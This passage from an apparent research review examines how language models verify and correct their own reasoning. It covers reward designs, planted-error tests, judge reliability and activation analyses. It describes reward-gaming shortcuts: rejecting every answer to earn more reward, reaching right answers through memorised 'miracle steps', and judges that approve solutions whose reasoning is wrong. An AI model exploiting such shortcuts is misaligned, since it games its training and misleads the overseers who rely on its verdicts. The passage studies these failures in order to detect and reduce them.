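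Because the pairs are restricted, the model gets no practice at recognising that both solutions are wrong. The training data also encourages the model to approve programs. If half the pairs contain two correct programs and half contain one, a model that calls everything correct earns 0.75 on average. These problems matter less when the model is choosing the best of several programs, which is how the team used it, than when it is deciding whether an answer needs revision.

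When choosing among 16 programs, a model trained to compare programs in pairs solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench-v5, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to grade programs one at a time. On three benchmarks, its first attempts also scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than those of a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is reasonably fair because every version had eight outputs per problem, and the pairwise model used half of its outputs for verification.

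### An answer and a verdict in one response

Grading in a separate step makes training slower. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) have the model write its solution and its verdict in the same response, as S2R did with its checks. A single reward covers both:

| Answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
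| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Early in training, the models judged almost all their answers correct, so their verdicts became more accurate only as their answers did. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Later, when the answers improved more slowly, the models could raise their reward further by identifying errors, and their verdicts became more accurate than their answers.

However, the reward also creates the opposite shortcut. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right but cannot tell which ones. Always saying "Correct" earns p on average, and always saying "Incorrect" earns 0.25 + 0.25p, which is higher when p is below one third. A small model facing hard problems can therefore earn more by rejecting all its answers than by accepting them all.

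This makes some of the results less impressive than they look. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, I have added the score that it would get by giving every answer in a test the same verdict, whichever of the two works better:

| Test | Answers right | Verdicts right | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.8% | 81.0% | 56.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.6% | 83.1% | 69.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 81.9% | 77.6% |
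| Minerva | 18.7% | 61.4% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 91.7% | 95.4% |

The 91.7% on AIME is the highest verdict score in the paper, but it is lower than the model would get by rejecting every answer. On MATH-500 and AMC, the model clearly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected would show this directly.

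Training with FABSVer took 51% to 71% as long as with RISE, an earlier method that grades in a separate step. Average solving accuracy was 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than with a reward for answers alone. The lead was 0.8 to 1.6 points without another change, in which the team periodically let the model drift further from its starting point.

### Whether solving and checking improve together

Models would not need extra training in checking their work if learning to solve problems also made them better at it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training two copies of the same model for 1,000 steps each. One copy earned rewards only for solving mathematics problems. The other answered the same kind of problems but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether its answers were right.

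For the second copy, a program labelled each answer using the answer key. The team discarded problems that the model never solved and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The table gives average solving accuracy on six benchmarks, and verdict accuracy on another model's solutions:

| Model | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, trained to solve | Verdicts, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
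|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve did not improve the two smaller models' judgement, while training to judge produced about the same solving accuracy as training to solve. The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens when trained to judge, compared with 4,458 when trained to solve.

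Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge helps a model solve problems, but learning to solve does not help it judge. The exception was the 7B model, whose verdicts improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, nearly as much as when it was trained to judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found that models that solved more problems were better at judging whether their own answers were right (a correlation of 0.63), though they could get worse at judging the reasoning step by step. Whether solving helps with judging may therefore depend on the model's size and on whether it is judging answers or individual steps.

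Pan and colleagues' results fit the asymmetry better. Their 7B model trained only to give right answers solved 41.7% of problems and gave the right verdict on 46.6%, which is about what we would expect if it called nearly every answer correct.

The other half of the claim, that learning to judge improves solving, depends partly on a weak comparison. With majority voting on MATH-500, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Training to judge did help, but it only matched training to solve, which had itself helped little. The 7B model trained to solve scored 70.9% on the same test without voting, while Pan and colleagues report 73.8% for the untrained model under different settings, so training to solve may have gone badly here.

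Training a model to judge answers may also be similar to training it to solve problems. Ma and colleagues found with S2R that models often check an answer by solving the problem again. A model that does this practices solving even though the reward depends only on its verdict. Counting how often the trained model solved the problem again would help to settle how similar the two kinds of training are.

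The practical conclusion that alternating between the two kinds of training improves solving is better supported. Among the methods that included training to solve, alternating gave the best average solving accuracy, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, which is 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points above training to solve alone.

### Right answers for bad reasons

When the label comes from an answer key, a model learns to approve any solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such solutions in a Qwen3-4B model trained with an outcome reward. They sorted the faults into six types. In one, a model cancels the 6s in 16/64 and still gets the correct answer, 1/4. In another, it assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and the assumption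 happens to give the right answer.

A miracle step is a jump to the right result with no valid derivation. One problem is to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer. The model tries two pairs, rejects both, and then writes down the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It checks this pair only for n = 1 and declares the problem solved.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had sometimes memorised the answer. To test this, they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They consider memorisation a likely but unproven cause of miracle steps, since some answers may just be easier to guess. If it is the cause, it weakens Wen and colleagues' case for outcome rewards, because a model that has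 memorised the answer can reach it without sound reasoning.

To detect these faults, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, listing what any valid solution must establish. The rubrics require an explicit link between steps, so a solution loses points if it jumps to the answer or claims a general result after testing a few cases. The team trained a small reward model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. It identified flawed solutions with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model given only descriptions of the fault types. However, 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 had bad reasoning.

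The team then used this score as the reward in place of the outcome reward:

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking their conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |
| AIME 2024 problems with a sound solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which the team attributes to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for small mistakes.

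I would treat the last row with caution because Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and with 1,024 attempts even rare mistakes matter. If 200 attempts reach the right answer by bad reasoning and Gemini has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one, there is a 98% chance that it approves at least one. Gemini had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but a sample graded entirely by people would be stronger evidence.

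## Planting errors to test whether correction is real

Nobody knows in advance where a model's reasoning will go wrong, so Mang and colleagues relied on Gemini to decide which solutions were sound. With error injection, an experimenter plants a known error at a known step and has the model continue from there. This makes two of the four tests in the first section, selectivity and use, easier to run.

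### One planted error, step by step

Suppose that a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 of them. A correct trace is "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 70 = 26. The answer is 26." The test works as follows:

1. Cut the trace after the first step and change 96 to 86.
2. Have the model continue from there several times, since its output varies.
3. Record whether each continuation reports an error, whether it points to the right step, and whether it reaches 26.
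4. Do the same with the unaltered first step, and count the false alarms and the right answers lost.

Some possible continuations are:

| First step | Continuation | Reports an error? | Right step? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 70 = 16. | No | No | Wrong |
| 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 70 = 16. Something seems off, but I'll say 16. | Yes | No | Wrong |
| 12 × 8 = 86 | Wait, 12 × 8 is 98, so 28 are left. | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
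| 12 × 8 = 86 | Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so 26 are left. | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 12 × 8 = 86 | 96 − 70 = 26. | No | No | Right |
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Wait, 12 × 8 is 86, so 16 are left. | Yes (false alarm) | None to find | Wrong |
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Let me check that. Yes, 96, so 26 are left. | No | None to find | Right |

After a planted error, a model can write "96 − 70 = 26" and reach the right answer without reporting the error, so the final answer alone cannot show that the model detected it. The clean traces are needed to test selectivity, meaning whether the model makes corrections only when there is an error. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) includes 80 clean tasks in its benchmark of 440 for this reason. However, it counts a correction as harmful only when the system's own error score rises, so it misses cases where the system replaces a right answer with a wrong one and the score does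 not rise.

A planted error may also be unlike the errors a model makes by itself, a mismatch that already mattered in the SCoRe experiments.

### Failing to notice an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the models' own errors and planting doubt about them. Four open-weight models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH. After each step, the models wrote, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right.

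Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that failures would not just reflect problems beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solution, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 traces. In a preliminary test on labelled solutions, Claude had found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and wrongly reported an error in 3 of 100 correct ones.

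The table shows the models' confidence that everything so far was right, and how often it fell by at least 10 points:

| Model | Confidence at the first wrong step | Fell at a wrong step | Fell at a matched correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Theron also measured how well this confidence separated the steps before an error from the steps after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored between 0.502 and 0.600. The step number alone scored between 0.692 and 0.739, because later steps are more likely to come after an error.

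A model might detect an error internally and still write 95% out of habit. Theron acknowledges this possibility and did not test the probabilities that the models assigned to their own tokens. But the models rarely expressed doubt in words either. When they continued from a wrong step with their own percentages in place, they used words such as "wait" or "mistake" in only 0.5% to 7.7% of continuations. Qwen used them in 1.4% but reached the right answer in 21.4%, so nearly all of its recoveries came without such words, as in the continuation that replaces 86 with 96.

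### Failing to repair it

To see whether the models could have fixed the errors they missed, Theron cut traces right after the wrong step and changed the text that followed. One version replaced both percentages with 95% and another with 10%. A third kept the model's own percentages and added a statement that the step seemed to contain an error. Theron also tried the 10% version with an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%. In total, the models wrote 27,568 continuations, 6,368 of them from correct steps.

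The table gives the share of continuations from wrong steps that reached the right answer:

| Model | Own percentages | 95% | 10% | 10% and instruction | Told which step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

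Planting doubt helped every model, but most repairs still failed, and the low solve rates don't show what went wrong. Theron writes that solve rates stayed below 40% in every condition. That is true for three of the models, but Phi-4 reached 43.0% when told where the error was. This figure comes from only 25 traces, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 63%.

Theron concludes that self-correction fails mainly because the models do not notice their errors. Phi-4's results fit this best. Out of 100 errors, it recovered from 3 without help and from 43 when told where to look. Qwen recovered from 21 and 37, so perfect detection would fix about 16 more traces and leave 63 wrong. Mistral would still fail on 87. Claude caused some of these failures by pointing to the wrong step, but probably not most of them.

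Starting again might work better than attempting a repair. Theron counted the original attempts at the selected problems and found that about 42% were right for Mistral, 55% for Llama, and 60% or 61% for Phi-4 and Qwen. The comparison is biased toward fresh attempts, because errors come disproportionately from the problems a model finds hardest. A fair test would give each model a new attempt at the problems whose solutions it had to repair.

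### What planted doubt does to correct work

The clean traces show how little the models' doubts depended on the reasoning. The table covers the 10% version with the instruction, except for one column that gives the 95% version for comparison:

| Model | Backtracked after a wrong step | Backtracked after a correct step | Still right after a correct step, 95% | Still right after a correct step, 10% |
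|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.7% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 83.5% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Llama and Phi-4 each backtracked as often when there was nothing to fix as when there was an error. They were following the instruction, which is reasonable, but a selective model would then have confirmed its correct work. Llama's accuracy fell by 23 points, while Phi-4's loss was not statistically significant.

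The models might still benefit from planted doubt if some external monitor decided when to plant it. Suppose that a share π of the monitor's warnings are right, that a right warning raises accuracy by g points, and that a false alarm lowers it by l points. The expected change is πg − (1 − π)l, which is positive when

π > l/(g + l).

For Llama, g is 15.9 and l is 22.8, so at least 59% of the warnings must be right. For Qwen, g is 15.0 and l is 5.8, so about 28% is enough. A monitor that was right half the time would help Qwen and harm Llama. However, these gains are measured against the 95% version. Planting doubt gained only 11.8 points over leaving Qwen's own percentages in place, so Qwen's real threshold may be higher.

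A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, it would raise at least one over five correct steps 23% of the time. Theron counts all of that 23% as lost accuracy, but most continuations survived a false alarm. At Llama's rate, the loss would be about 5 points.

All four are small instruction-tuned models. They were trained without the reinforcement learning that produced long reflective traces in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Theron warns against extending the results to models trained with it.

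### Frontier models reviewing a decision

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models, including some of the newest. They planted errors in a simulator that predicts how fast a computer system will run, rather than in the model's reasoning. The model reads the simulator's code and predictions, then chooses the fastest of four designs. One planted error gives every transfer between processors its own connection, although in the specification all transfers share one.

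Each error appears in two problems. It distorts the predictions in both but changes which design is best in only one. A model gets half of the problems right if it always trusts the simulator, and at most half if it always rejects the simulator's recommendation. The test therefore measures whether a model can tell when an error changes the best design, which is harder than reporting that an error exists.

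After the first choice, the team asked the model to review it, without giving any new evidence or saying whether it was right. The table covers 174 choices per model, from 58 problems attempted three times:

| Model | Right at first | Corrected in review | Newly wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
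| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the most corrections, 31, and introduced 10 new errors. Every correction came on a problem where the simulator's recommendation was wrong, and every new error on one where it was right. The review evidently made the model more willing to reject the simulator, and the model was somewhat selective about when it did. GPT-5.6 Terra's 17 corrections and 15 new errors look more like a general loss of trust in the simulator.

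GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved differently. They had at first rejected some sound recommendations, and the review mostly restored those recommendations. Astra corrected two thirds of its wrong choices and changed fewer than 1% of its right ones to wrong ones, which is strong evidence that it revised selectively on these problems.

Across all thirteen models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the planted error still chose the wrong design. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the simulator's code with the specification before choosing, the number of responses that identified the error rose from 112 to 166, but the number that chose the right design after review rose only from 110 to 119.

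The review may have caused less of the improvement than the table suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the faulty code in only 4% of conversations by the end of its first turn, but in 80% by the end of the conversation, so much of its improvement could come from opening a file it had skipped. The team also did not compare the review with an independent second attempt. All the problems concern one kind of computer system.

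### Planting errors to test the judge

Theron checked Claude against known errors before relying on it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) applies the same kind of check to CoT-Pass@K, a metric from Wen and colleagues that counts a right answer only if a judge approves the reasoning.

The team took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four altered versions of each. In the baker's problem, the first alteration would change 96 to 86 partway through the solution and keep the final answer of 26. The second would delete the last quarter of the reasoning and keep the answer. The third would change only the final answer, to 16 for example, and the fourth would replace every 26 with 16.

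Three models judged every version. R1-distill is the 8-billion-parameter judge that Wen and colleagues used. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted:

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed, answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted, answer right | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
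| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges accepted solutions with a wrong number in the middle as often as unaltered ones. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning also used the same wrong value. That version contains more false statements, so a judge checking the mathematics should have accepted it less often. These two judges seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers, whether or not the reasoning used the same wrong value.

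A changed digit in a long solution can look like a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps. A judge might miss such errors and still catch a missing argument. But deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by at most 8 points, which makes this defence of the judges less convincing.

The judges do respond to some differences between real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the right answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer ones. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring its approval lowered the older models' scores by 19.7 points on average and the newer models' by 4.1. The metric therefore adds little for current small models. It also supports Wen and colleagues' case for outcome rewards less strongly than their mathematics results suggested, though their programming results do not depend on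 a judge.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's response to planted errors alongside any result that depends on that judge. They also recommend reporting the score with and without the judge at several token limits, because a judge that runs out of tokens gives no approval, which can look like a rejection.

### False statements that are not mistakes

Conversely, a judge that marked every false statement as an error would fault correct refutations. The first section's proof about even squares, for example, needs the false supposition that some odd number has an even square, so a reward that subtracted a point for each false step would penalise it.

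In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They split 1,260 traces from five models into 247,700 steps and labelled how the steps relate, for example whether one supports, checks or contradicts another. They found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, or about one for every eight traces. In another 2,514, the model searched through possibilities by assuming one after another. Gemini models supplied most of the labels, and their links between steps matched the human labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.646), so the counts are approximate.

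When a model assumes something in order to refute it, that assumption needs its own scoring rule. A judge should check that the contradiction follows and that the model then drops the assumption. An algebra mistake in the steps that follow from the assumption is still an error, even though those steps rest on a false premise. Researchers who count corrections should leave out these assumptions, or every proof by contradiction would count as a self-correction.

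The location of a planted error also matters. In the three reasoning models studied, only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and 6.0% contributed to a final answer that was still right. If an experimenter plants an error in a step that the model would never have used, a right final answer does not show that the model corrected the error.

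The labels also capture corrections that other methods miss. Kang and colleagues could not count a correction made before the first candidate answer, but Lee and colleagues found that models check intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and final answers about 6 times. When a model explicitly revised an intermediate step, the original was correct 64% of the time and the revision 84%. Revision therefore improved accuracy, although most of the revised steps had already been correct.

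### Whether the model uses the check it writes

A model may write a check that has no effect on what it does next. One way to test this is to hide an earlier step from the model's internal processing and measure how much the probabilities of later words change. *ReasoningFlow* compared this measure with its own labelled links between steps in traces from QwQ-32B. The measure predicted the links barely better than assuming each step depends on the steps just before it. The text may therefore misrepresent what the model relies on, or the measure may be too noisy to show whether it does.

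Other researchers intervene on activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each word. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training recipe to teach Qwen2.5-3B a single game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another and ends each attempt with "(not 28)" or "(this works)". Because the verdict always comes in the same place, the team knew where in the model's output to examine the activations.

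They made three kinds of intervention:

- They trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the activations just before it, usually with over 90% accuracy. Adding the classifier's direction to the activations could make the model declare success without a solution, or deny success when it had one.
- They switched off the parts of the later layers most closely aligned with the "success" direction, which was under 1% of the total. The model became less certain but still accepted right answers. The probability of the word "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the text of the paper, or to 0.54 according to a figure caption.
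- They disabled attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Of 576 heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model had found a solution. Disabling these stopped the model from recognising right answers, and a selected set of only three was enough.

This is good evidence that the model uses its check, because the verdict depends on a comparison with the target. But the comparison is unusually simple, because the question already contains the right result and the model only has to match two numbers. A wrong step in a proof has no given answer to compare it with. Different selection methods also found different small sets of heads, so the three heads are one critical part of the mechanism but not all of it. The team found similar components in the model before reinforcement learning and in a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

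In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where backtracking comes from by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They used GPT-4o to mark where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. They then ran the original model on the same traces, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, and subtracted its average activation across the full traces. The difference is a direction in the original model's activations that tends to precede backtracking.

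Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the original model's activations did not. The direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait". It had a larger effect than random noise or directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step, though the noise also had some effect. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a signal already present in the original model. This fits the evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero that some of what a model needs for reflection comes from pretraining.

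The experiment covers one pair of models, and the direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. The team mainly measured how often two words appeared, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of strategy marked by such words seldom led to right answers. The team did not measure whether the added backtracking corrected any errors. Adding the direction after known errors and after correct steps, as Theron did with percentages, would show whether it produces corrections or only more hesitation.
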